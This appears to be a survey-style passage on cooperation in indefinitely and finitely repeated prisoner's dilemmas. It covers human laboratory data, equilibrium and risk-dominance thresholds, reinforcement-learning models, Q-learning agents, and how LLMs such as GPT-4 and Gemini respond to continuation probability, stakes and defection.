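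In indefinitely repeated games, giving an agent the same payoffs and continuation probability as people may not be enough for a fair comparison. In *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021) found that the number of rounds people happened to play in their early supergames had a substantial effect on their cooperation in later ones. Two human sessions with identical rules can therefore produce different levels of cooperation because their early supergames happened to differ in length. An LLM that starts each supergame with an empty history has no experience of earlier ones, so it is more natural to compare it with a person in their first supergame than with a practised player in their tenth.

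No human baseline fully solves the problem of stakes. LLMs play for no money, so people making hypothetical choices would be the closest match in procedure. But if the aim is to predict what people do when money is at stake, the agent should be compared with paid participants, and any gap due to the missing payment counts as error in the agent's predictions. The choice of population also depends on the purpose. Bin Tareaf notes that SILICA's human results come overwhelmingly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so an agent that matched all of them would still match only a narrow part of humanity.

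*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs published experiments from their full protocols and puts LLM agents through the same sequence of trials as the human participants. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends that researchers register their human baseline before they run the model, so that they can't pick whichever published figure fits best.

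Using a single experiment with the right design as the benchmark also has a drawback, because cooperation rates can differ between groups of people. The students in Heuer and Orland's experiment cooperated 20 percentage points more often than earlier participants had with the same payoffs. The two groups would have failed an equivalence test with a margin of ten percentage points.

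## Payoffs and the prospect of future play in the prisoner's dilemma

People cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they gain less by defecting and when the game is more likely to continue. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied both conditions in an experiment published in 2011. A lone defector always received 50 points and the partner 12, and if both defected, each received 25. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) pooled this experiment with others and tabulated the cooperation rates. When mutual cooperation earned each player 32 points and the probability of another round (δ) was 0.5, people cooperated in 10% of decisions. When it earned them 48 points and δ was 0.75, they cooperated in 76%.

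The prospect of another round raises cooperation even when the average number of rounds stays the same. An earlier experiment by Dal Bó, also in Nay and Vorobeychik's table, compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same average length. People cooperated in 12–13% of decisions when they knew there would be two rounds, and in 23–31% when the game lasted two rounds on average. The rates were 24–25% in games fixed at four rounds and 35–36% in games that averaged four.

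These effects depend on experience. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite Dal Bó and Fréchette's finding that δ had no apparent effect on how people played their first supergame but a substantial effect later in the session. People seem to learn by playing whether cooperation is worthwhile in a particular game.

### Two thresholds for cooperation

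To compare games with different payoffs, economists put them on a common scale. They subtract the payoff for mutual defection, P, from every payoff and divide by R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g and the partner gets −l, where

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

The gain g is the extra payoff a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, and the loss l is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating with a defector. They correspond to Mengel's temptation and risk, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and l is (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

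The first threshold gives the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Cooperating earns 1 in every round, an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which means δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

For the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. It does not depend on l, the loss from being exploited, because each player is certain that the other will cooperate.

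Real players have no such certainty. The second threshold assumes that the partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect in every round. Grim trigger then earns 1/(1 − δ) half the time and −l the other half. Constant defection earns 1 + g half the time and 0 the other half. Grim trigger does at least as well when

1/(1 − δ) − l ≥ 1 + g, which means δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

Above this threshold, cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who has no idea which of the two strategies the partner will use. The threshold is 0.6 for the usual payoffs.

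The even odds are a convention and don't describe anyone's actual beliefs. A related calculation shows how confident a player needs to be. Grim trigger beats constant defection if the chance that the partner also plays it exceeds

(1 − δ)l / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)).

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.5, the required chance is 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only for someone who is certain that the partner will cooperate. The required chance falls to one half at δ = 0.6 and one in seven at δ = 0.8. A game that barely passes the equilibrium threshold therefore gives a doubtful player no reason to cooperate, which is the main reason the risk-dominance threshold predicts human behaviour better.

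The six versions of Dal Bó and Fréchette's game illustrate the difference. The cooperation rates are those in Nay and Vorobeychik's table.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | g | l | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation, δ = 0.5 | Cooperation, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 18% | 59% |
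| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 35% | 76% |

Cooperation could be an equilibrium in every version except the one at the top left. In two of those five versions, δ was above the equilibrium threshold but below the risk-dominance threshold, and the cooperation rates were only 18% and 20%. The other three, where δ was above both thresholds, had the highest rates.

### The evidence from 161 sessions

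Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the thresholds on much more data. They combined a collection that Dal Bó and Fréchette assembled in 2018 with data from four later papers, for a total of 161 laboratory sessions, 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. Everyone played several supergames for money with randomly chosen partners, and the payoffs and δ stayed the same throughout a session.

| Continuation probability | Sessions | Cooperation rate |
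|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 20 | 10.5% |
| Above the equilibrium threshold only | 28 | 18.6% |
| Above both thresholds | 113 | 53.6% |

Passing the equilibrium threshold adds about eight percentage points to the cooperation rate, and passing the risk-dominance threshold adds 35. But passing either threshold does not ensure cooperation, since people still defected in nearly half of their decisions when cooperation was risk-dominant. Cooperation also depends on the distance from the risk-dominance threshold, which Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder measure as Δ, defined as δ minus that threshold. As a session went on, first-round cooperation in new supergames rose when Δ was above 0.15, fell when Δ was negative, and stayed at about 50% in between.

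Most of the difference between games arises in these first rounds. In the online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2022) split the data into two roughly equal parts at a margin of 0.13. People cooperated in 70% of first rounds above that point and 32% at or below it. The outcome of the first round accounted for 58% of the variation in how much a participant cooperated in the rest of the supergame. The payoffs and δ alone accounted for 19%, and adding them to the first-round outcome raised the 58% by less than one percentage point. After the first round, people responded to the previous round in much the same way in all the games.

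Cooperation rates could vary widely even among sessions with similar margins. In games with Δ between 0 and 0.15, the middle 90% of sessions had cooperation rates from 15% to 70%, compared with 3% to 26% in games below the equilibrium threshold. A human baseline from a single session is therefore least reliable just above the risk-dominance threshold, where agents with cooperation rates of 20% and 65% would both fall within the human range.

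### A learning model with six parameters

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder wanted to predict cooperation in a session before anyone had played. Their model is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which players learn only how to begin a supergame. The chance that a player cooperates in the first round is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(c + b × Δ + E))).

Here c sets the general level of cooperation, b sets the direct effect of the margin Δ, and E is the player's experience, which starts at zero. This S-shaped function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. After each supergame, experience changes by

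new E = old E + λ × A × V,

where A is +1 if the player cooperated in the first round and −1 if the player defected. V is the player's total payoff in the supergame on the normalised scale, and λ sets how strongly payoffs affect the next choice. A good result makes the player more likely to begin in the same way again.

The other three parameters are the chances that a player cooperates in any later round, estimated at 99.5% if both players cooperated in the previous round, 35.5% if only one did, and 1.2% if neither did. These chances are the same for every player and every game, and they don't change with experience. If both players cooperate in the first round, or both defect, they will usually keep doing so for the rest of the supergame.

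The estimates for the first-round parameters are c = −0.268, b = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.8, the margin Δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For a new player, the sum inside the function is c + b × Δ = −0.268 + 0.258 = −0.01, so the probability of cooperating is just under 50%. If the first supergame lasts the expected five rounds and both players cooperate throughout, V is 5 and experience rises to 0.182 × 5 = 0.91. The sum is then 0.90, and the probability of cooperating at the start of the next supergame rises to 71%.

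| First supergame, five rounds | Total payoff V | Chance of cooperating at the start of the next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 5 | 71% |
| Player defects against a cooperator, then both defect | 2 | 41% |
| Player cooperates with a defector, then both defect | −0.5 | 47% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 50% |

Being exploited once hardly discourages a cooperator in this game, while exploiting someone makes a player noticeably more likely to defect next time. The reward for starting with cooperation builds up over many rounds, whereas the reward for exploiting a partner comes all at once. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would raise the probability of cooperating to only 59%, but ten would raise it to 86%. The model can thus reproduce people's tendency to cooperate more after long supergames, which Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer found to persist through a session.

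To predict a session, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated a large population of such players going through supergames of the same lengths as the real ones, without using any information about what the session's participants did. They estimated the parameters on nine tenths of the sessions, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every session. In a harder test, they divided the games into five groups by margin and predicted each group from the other four. In a third test, they used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others.

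| Mean squared error for average cooperation | New sessions | New kinds of game | Second halves of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 0.0517 | 0.0885 | 0.0695 |
| Linear regression on Δ | 0.0189 | 0.0255 | 0.0281 |
| Best machine-learning method | 0.0143 | 0.0235 | 0.0254 |
| Six-parameter model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 | 0.0220 |

For new sessions, the model is typically off by about 12 percentage points (the square root of its mean squared error, 0.0138). It is significantly better than the regression but only about as good as the best machine-learning method. On games unlike those used for fitting, its typical error is about 13 points, compared with about 15 for the best machine-learning method, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. It does significantly better than the other machine-learning methods on these games, which suggests that it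 captures something about learning that carries over from one game to another. Nay and Vorobeychik instead used regressions to predict each choice from the payoffs and the previous round, and correctly predicted 86% of individual choices in games left out of the fitting. That task is easier in one respect, because the regressions use the players' actual choices in the previous round.

Making the learning model more complex did not improve its predictions much. A version with two types of player reduced the error for new sessions only from 0.0138 to 0.0136, and versions in which players chose among fixed strategies such as tit for tat were significantly worse. Players who start out identical can come to behave very differently because they meet different partners, so a participant who always defects may have had bad luck with early partners. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder warn that ignoring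 this possibility can make people seem more different by nature than they are.

They also used the model to separate the direct effect of the game's parameters from the effect of experience. In the last supergame of each session, experience accounted for about 88% of the variation between treatments in predicted first-round cooperation, and the direct effect of Δ accounted for the rest. Payoffs determine V, and V determines what players learn, so payoffs still influence behaviour, but mostly through experience. These shares come from the fitted model, and a different model of how people begin could divide the variation differently.

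Cooperation may not settle at a predictable level even after long experience. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with δ = 0.5 and a payoff of 48 for mutual cooperation. After 10,000 supergames among 14 players, cooperation rates in the middle 90% of simulated populations ranged from 0% to 79%. When they increased the population to 1,000 and gave every supergame its expected length, the range narrowed to between 44% and 49%. Most of the uncertainty in the small populations therefore came from random matching and random supergame lengths. An agent trained once with one partner could be just as unrepresentative of similar agents as one laboratory session is of people.

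### Q-learning agents in the same games

The agents in the six-parameter model use a learning rule chosen to fit human behavior. Q-learning agents learn from reward alone, so it would be more surprising if they resembled people. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of Q-learning agents the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment and extended the range of δ to 0.95. They used existing human data for most combinations of payoffs and δ, and recruited 240 participants at laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play the four that people had not yet played.

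In the main version, each agent remembers only the previous round and so stores eight values. After every round it updates the value Q of the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α was 0.15. The parameter δ is the weight the agent gives to future rewards, while in laboratory experiments with people it is the chance of another round. The two are equivalent for players who care only about their expected earnings.

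Suppose two agents play for the usual payoffs with δ = 0.8, and both have just cooperated. If an agent values further cooperation at 10 and both cooperate again, the new value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.8 × 10) = 10.15. If both keep cooperating, the value rises slowly towards 15, the worth of receiving 3 in every round. The agent can learn the long-run value of cooperation, but only from rounds in which its partner also cooperates.

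Agents have difficulty learning to cooperate because they begin by choosing at random and explore less over time. Against a partner who chooses at random, defection always pays more in the current round. Once both agents have learned to defect, each situation is worth 5 to them, the value of receiving 1 in every round forever with a discount factor of 0.8. An agent that then tries cooperating alone gets 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, less than the 5 from defecting, so its estimate of the value of cooperating falls. If both try cooperating in the same round, each gets 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the estimate rises. But such joint attempts are rare, and an agent loses more by cooperating alone when l is large.

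Kasberger and colleagues trained each pair until neither agent had changed its preferred actions for 100 million rounds, stopping after a billion rounds at most. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each game. Each cell in the table shows the human cooperation rate first and the agents' second.

| Continuation probability | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Mutual cooperation pays 40 | Mutual cooperation pays 48 |
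|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The gap was largest in the game with δ = 0.75 and a payoff of 40, where cooperation is risk-dominant. In that game, people cooperated in 60% of decisions and the agents in less than 0.5%. Both respond to the same incentives, but the agents need much stronger ones before they start to cooperate.

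Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people have an advantage because they have practised cooperating all their lives and can interpret a partner's intentions. A person can cooperate in the hope that the partner will recognise the offer and return it. The Q-learning agent cannot represent such an offer, so it registers a failed attempt at cooperation only as a low payoff. This explanation fits the pattern, although the experiment does not test it directly.

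More exploration made the agents respond more sharply to the incentives, but it didn't make them more cooperative in every game. In the main version, random exploration alone updates each stored value an average of 20 times. When Kasberger and colleagues increased this to 1,000, the agents' cooperation rate rose slightly above people's in the two most favourable games, with δ at 0.95 and payoffs of 40 or 48. But it fell from 38% to about 8% with the same δ and a payoff of 32, and from 39% to about 20% with δ = 0.90 and a payoff of 40. The gap with people widened in six of the twelve games, narrowed in three and stayed the same in the other three, where the agents never cooperated.

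Even where agents and people both cooperate often, they use different strategies. With δ at 0.90 or 0.95 and a payoff of 48, more than half of the agents learned a strategy of cooperating only after a round of mutual defection, which Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift-lose-shift". Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in 50% of rounds. People in these games mostly used versions of tit for tat and grim trigger, which keep cooperation going as long as the partner cooperates. An average cooperation rate of 60% among the agents therefore includes many pairs that stop cooperating every second round.

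The comparison is not quite even, because people changed partners after each supergame while each agent kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the agents within groups of ten, as in the laboratory, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The agents' cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable games, so people still cooperated more than the agents.

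People and agents can differ by this much even when their cooperation is highly correlated. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) simulated pairs of Q-learning agents in 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rates and exploration rates, and compared their cooperation with that of people in 24 treatments from Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection of experiments. The correlation was above 0.8 after people had played about seven supergames.

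In Kasberger and colleagues' experiment, the twelve pairs of cooperation rates for people and agents have a correlation of about 0.87, although people cooperated 29 percentage points more on average. Correlation measures whether the two rates rise and fall together and ignores a constant difference between them. Schaefer's comparison was less direct, because it compared the share of people who cooperated in the first round with the share of agent pairs whose learned strategies could restore cooperation after mutual defection. It also matched each human treatment with the 100 simulations closest to it on two measures of the incentive to cooperate, rather than with agents playing exactly the same game. These results are good evidence that the same conditions favour cooperation in people and agents, but little evidence about whether the two cooperate equally often.

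Schaefer also proposed an alternative to the risk-dominance threshold, a measure that gives more weight to how strongly the payoffs pull players towards cooperation or defection. It predicted cooperation among the agents more accurately than the threshold did. In the human data, the two measures gave different predictions for only one treatment. People cooperated less than half the time in that treatment, as the new measure predicted, but one treatment is not enough evidence to show which measure is better.

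The kind of partner people face may also affect how well such thresholds predict their behaviour. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments in which people played against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising kind. Anyone using data on human play to predict how people will treat an artificial partner therefore has to consider what those people believe the partner is trying to do.

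### Do LLMs respond to the chance of another round?

An LLM can learn that a longer future favours cooperation without playing millions of rounds, because its training text contains a great deal of game theory and the prompt can state the continuation probability (δ). Early models nevertheless responded little, if at all, to that probability. In a 2023 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other in the same games as the Q-learning agents, and the copies cooperated at high rates that barely changed with δ or the payoff for mutual cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite a similar finding for GPT-4, which did not respond to changes in the continuation probability and was slow to forgive a defection. In Han and colleagues' network experiment, GPT-3.5 was similarly unresponsive to payoffs, cooperating about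 half the time whatever the benefits and costs.

Later models differ in how they respond to the prospect of future play. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance that a game would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so that δ was 0.90, 0.75 or 0.25. Google's Gemini cooperated less as δ fell. After cooperating with a partner who defected, it cooperated in the next round 3.4% of the time with δ at 0.90 and 1.7% with δ at 0.75. After defecting against a cooperator, it returned to cooperation 20.2% and 12.8% of the time, respectively. With δ at 0.25, it always defected. OpenAI's model, by contrast, became more forgiving as δ fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

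Gemini adjusted in the right direction, but it did so by changing its reactions during the supergame. In the human data, the continuation probability and payoffs mainly affect how people begin a supergame and have little effect on their later reactions. With the usual payoffs, δ = 0.25 is far below both thresholds, so a selfish player should defect at once. People come close to this in such games, cooperating 10.5% of the time on average. Gemini is closer to this selfish player than to the average participant, and the OpenAI model resembles neither.

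A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, starts out very cooperatively. Anwar and Georgalos had people play seven supergames with δ = 0.8, either against GPT-5.2 or, in one condition, against another person. The payoffs were 37 for a lone defector, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. These give an equilibrium threshold of 0.35 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.65. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of supergames in every condition it played in. The six-parameter model predicts that an inexperienced person would open with cooperation a little less than half the time, since δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold by only 0.15.

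People who played against GPT-5.2 without communication cooperated in 49% of rounds. This is within the ordinary human range for games with similar margins, even though their partner rarely defected first. GPT-5.2's high rate of cooperation in the first round suits a game in which cooperation is risk-dominant, but Anwar and Georgalos kept δ at 0.8 throughout, so a model that had learned to open with cooperation in every game would have produced the same result. Distinguishing between these explanations requires games on both sides of the thresholds, with enough supergames to show whether the model's first move changes with experience, as people's does. The prompt would also have to include the model's results from earlier supergames so that it could learn from them.

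### Do LLMs respond to the size of the stakes?

Multiplying every payoff in a game by four leaves g and l unchanged. Both thresholds therefore stay the same, and a theory based on them predicts no change in cooperation. But in a 2016 experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, people cooperated less when the stakes were higher. In the experiment, 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot games without learning the results. In each game they had 100, 200 or 400 yen, which they could either keep or give up so that the other player received double.

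The wider evidence on stakes is mixed. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) note in *Homo-Silicus* that one study of a television game show found no important effect of stakes, while studies of another show found that players cooperated less when more money was at stake. In both shows, a player facing a defector lost nothing by cooperating, so the games were not strict prisoner's dilemmas.

Polachek and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They created 400 simulated students with each model and asked each student to choose at all three stakes, in one of four orders. None of the models reproduced the human pattern. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated about as often as people at 100 yen but slightly more often as the stakes rose. GPT-4 cooperated much less than people did, at nearly the same rate for all three amounts.

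The order of the games affected cooperation more than the amounts did. Each model cooperated most in the first game it saw and least in the third, whatever the stakes. When the amounts increased from 100 to 400 yen, cooperation fell, as it did among the Japanese students. But the models cooperated more at higher stakes when the amounts were presented in descending order. Testing only the ascending order would have made all three models appear to respond to stakes as people do.

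## Reciprocity and the last round in repeated play

People react to the previous round in much the same way in every game, so four probabilities largely describe their play after the first round, one for each combination of what the player and the partner just did.

The probabilities also give some everyday words exact meanings. A player shows reciprocity, or conditional cooperation, by cooperating more often after the partner has cooperated than after the partner has defected. Retaliation means defecting after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. Forgiveness means cooperating again after a partner's defection, either immediately or after the partner has returned to cooperation.

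### How people respond to the previous round

The table compares some well-known rules with the human results that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compiled from 161 laboratory sessions. Each figure is the chance of cooperating in the next round.

| | First round | Both cooperated | Player cooperated, partner defected | Player defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
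| Tit for tat | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People | 47.1% | 96.6% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| Number of human decisions | 64,830 | 59,436 | 16,704 | 16,704 | 74,624 |

Tit for tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats an action that earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches.

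People's choices fit none of these rules. If they had ignored their partners, the rate in every column would be close to their overall cooperation rate of 44.1%. If they had all played tit for tat, nearly everyone who had just defected against a cooperator would have cooperated next, but only a third did. People cooperated only 5.2% of the time after mutual defection, which is strong evidence against win-stay-lose-shift, because players following that rule would have cooperated in the next round.

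People cooperated in 31% of cases after a partner betrayed them. A mixture of people who each follow a different fixed rule could produce intermediate averages like this, but not if the only rules are tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection, which all require defection after a betrayal. Mistakes could explain some of the cooperation. But even with an allowance for mistakes, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's models of fixed rules were less accurate than their six-parameter model.

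That model uses a "semi-grim" rule, which Yves Breitmoser proposed in 2015. A semi-grim player nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation, rarely does so after mutual defection, and has the same intermediate chance of cooperating whether they were exploited or exploited the other player. People come close to this, with cooperation rates of 30.6% and 33.2% after the two kinds of mismatch. It is odd that the exploited player and the exploiter behave alike if retaliation is meant to punish the exploiter. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder caution that people may be unsure what to do rather than randomising on purpose.

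At the human rates, a breakdown is also hard to repair. Suppose two players choose independently at these rates. After a mismatch, both cooperate in the next round 10% of the time, both defect 46% of the time, and otherwise they mismatch again. Only about 18% of pairs that leave the mismatch therefore move to mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation, once established, lasts about 15 rounds on average, longer than most supergames.

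A semi-grim rule can even be an equilibrium. Anwar and Georgalos give the lowest continuation probability at which this is possible as

[(T − R) + (P − S)]/(T − S),

which is the risk-dominance threshold in different notation. With the usual payoffs, a semi-grim player in equilibrium at that threshold cooperates after a mismatch exactly one third of the time. The closeness to the human rates is probably a coincidence. With the payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, the corresponding figure is 71%, whereas people's reactions to a mismatch hardly vary from game to game.

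### Moody conditional cooperation

In games with several partners, a player's own last move seems to matter even more. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. A player who has just cooperated cooperates again with probability px + r, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. A player who has just defected cooperates with probability q, whatever the neighbours did.

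For example, let r be 0.3, p be 0.4 and q be 0.2. After cooperating, the player cooperates again 70% of the time if all the neighbours cooperated and 30% of the time if none did. After defecting, the player cooperates 20% of the time in both cases.

Cimini and Sánchez count at least five independent experiments with this pattern. Jelena Grujić and colleagues ran an early one with 169 volunteers on a lattice. The pattern describes the average player, but individuals differed greatly. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić and colleagues report that between 25% and 45% of players almost always defected or almost always cooperated.

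The two-player data only partly fit the pattern of moody conditional cooperation. The partner's last move made a difference of 66 percentage points to the cooperation rate among players who had just cooperated. Among those who had just defected, the difference was 28 points, still far from zero.

Moody cooperation is hard to explain as a strategy. A player who defected while the neighbours cooperated has good reason to think they would return cooperation, so it is strange for that player to ignore what they did. Cimini and Sánchez asked what process could lead a population to behave this way. They simulated 1,000 players who all followed the moody rule but began with different values of q, p and r, and then revised these values in one of several ways.

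When players copied others, few sets of values survived, and the survivors differed from one simulation to the next. Cooperation also depended on the shape of the network, unlike in the human experiments. When players moved towards the best reply to their neighbours' last choices, everyone ended up defecting. Only reinforcement learning, in which players raised or lowered their values according to whether their own payoff had met an aspiration level, produced stable moody cooperators. These players settled at about 30% cooperation on every kind of network, with values of q, p and r compatible with those in the experiments.

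These players were moody from the start, so the simulation explains why the pattern lasts but not where it comes from. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, removed that assumption. Each of their players has a single probability of cooperating, p, and doesn't see what the neighbours do. The player learns only the payoff r, averaged over four neighbours, and compares it with a fixed aspiration level A. The comparison gives a stimulus

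s = tanh(β(r − A)),

where β is the player's sensitivity and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A positive stimulus makes the player more likely to repeat the last action, and a negative one makes the player less likely to. After cooperating, for instance, the new p is p + (1 − p)s if s is positive and p + ps if it is negative.

The next table shows this calculation for the usual payoffs, with A = 0.5, β = 0.4 and a player whose p starts at 50%.

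| Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff from cooperating | New p after cooperating | Payoff from defecting | New p after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Two of four | 1.5 | 69% | 3 | 12% |
| All four | 3 | 88% | 5 | 3% |

Among cooperators, a player who cooperated earned a good payoff and so cooperates more, while a player who defected earned an even better payoff and so defects more. The cooperator seems to be returning a kindness and the defector seems indifferent to it, but neither has any concern for the neighbours or any information about them. Habitual defectors already have a probability of cooperating, p, close to zero. It can't fall much further, so the average line for defectors can look almost flat.

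Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such players on a lattice for 25 rounds and reversed a fifth of their choices at random to represent mistakes. Moody cooperation appeared when the aspiration level was between 0 and 1 and the sensitivity was not too low. It also appeared on other networks and in a public goods game.

### Do people learn this way?

Payoff-driven learning is enough to produce the moody pattern in simulations, but it may not be what produces the pattern in people. In the experiments, people could usually see their neighbours' choices and may well have responded to them directly.

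Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, compared the explanations on human data. They had participants play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game in groups of four, either with the same partners throughout or with new ones each round. They then fitted four models to 4,000 decisions: two reinforcement learning models, a moody rule and a simple conditional rule. Overall, the learning models described the data about as well as the moody rule. The learning models did better in the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, where people did not respond to others' cooperation, while the moody rule did better in the public goods game with fixed partners.

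This tie doesn't settle the question, and the details weaken the case for learning. These participants were not moody in the original sense, because with fixed partners, even those who had just defected cooperated more when others had cooperated, much like the players in the two-player table.

The three studies all support some form of reinforcement learning, but they also differ on the aspiration level. Cimini and Sánchez got their best results with an aspiration between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and they called anything lower "at least questionable". Ezaki and colleagues needed an aspiration below the payoff for mutual defection. When Horita and colleagues estimated the aspiration from people's choices, it fell below the lowest payoff in the game, so every outcome counted as a success. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, an aspiration that low mostly eliminated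 the moody pattern.

In the two-player game, with an aspiration between 0 and 1, a learning agent that has just defected should be less likely to switch to cooperation after earning 5 from a cooperator than after earning 1 from another defector. People did the opposite, cooperating 33% of the time after earning 5 and 5% of the time after earning 1. These averages alone don't settle whether the learning model is wrong, because habitual defectors account for many of the mutual defections and pull the 5% figure down.

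Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that people learn from payoffs how to open a supergame. Letting the simulated players also learn their later reactions did not improve the predictions. A direct test would vary a player's payoff while holding the partner's behaviour constant. This change should affect a player who learns only from payoffs but not one who reciprocates.

### The last round

When players know the number of rounds, reciprocity gives them no reason to cooperate in the last one, because nobody can reward or punish what they do in it. Backward induction extends this reasoning to the whole game, but people follow it only partly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that experienced players tend towards threshold strategies, which means they cooperate as long as their partner does, up to a certain round, and defect from then on. A typical successful pair therefore cooperates for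 most of the game and stops near the end.

The payoffs explain why cooperation breaks down late. Suppose a partner in a ten-round game with the usual payoffs cooperates until someone defects, and defects in round ten regardless. A player who also starts by cooperating earns the following totals, depending on when they first defect.

| Round of the player's first defection | Total points |
|---|---|
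| 7 | 26 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 9 | 30 |
| 10 | 28 |
| Never | 27 |

A player earns the most by defecting one round before the partner does, and loses two points for each round earlier than that. Someone who reasoned backward from the last round and so defected from the first would earn only 14 points. Because the incentive is always to defect slightly earlier than others, cooperation should break down gradually from the end as players gain experience.

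Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that, among pairs that managed to cooperate, the first defection slowly moved earlier as people played more supergames, whatever the payoffs and the length of the game. In games that favoured cooperation, more people also learned to begin cooperatively, which could hide the earlier defections in an overall average. These opposing trends help to explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether experience reduces cooperation.

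If an agent matches people in finitely repeated games, its cooperation should fall sharply near the end of each supergame (one full sequence of rounds), and the fall should come earlier as it plays more supergames. An LLM that has access only to the current supergame cannot show this second pattern.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against simple programs, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. Players each received 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the other nothing.

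In these matches, GPT-4 played exactly as grim trigger would. Against a program that defected only in the first of ten rounds, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It cooperated in every round against a program that always cooperated and against a copy of itself.

People are much more forgiving than GPT-4 on average. At the rates in the human table, a player in GPT-4's position would cooperate again in round two 31% of the time and in each later round 33% of the time, so only about 3% would keep defecting to the end. The real share would be higher, because some people defect persistently and those rates come from games without a known end, but it would still be far from GPT-4's behaviour.

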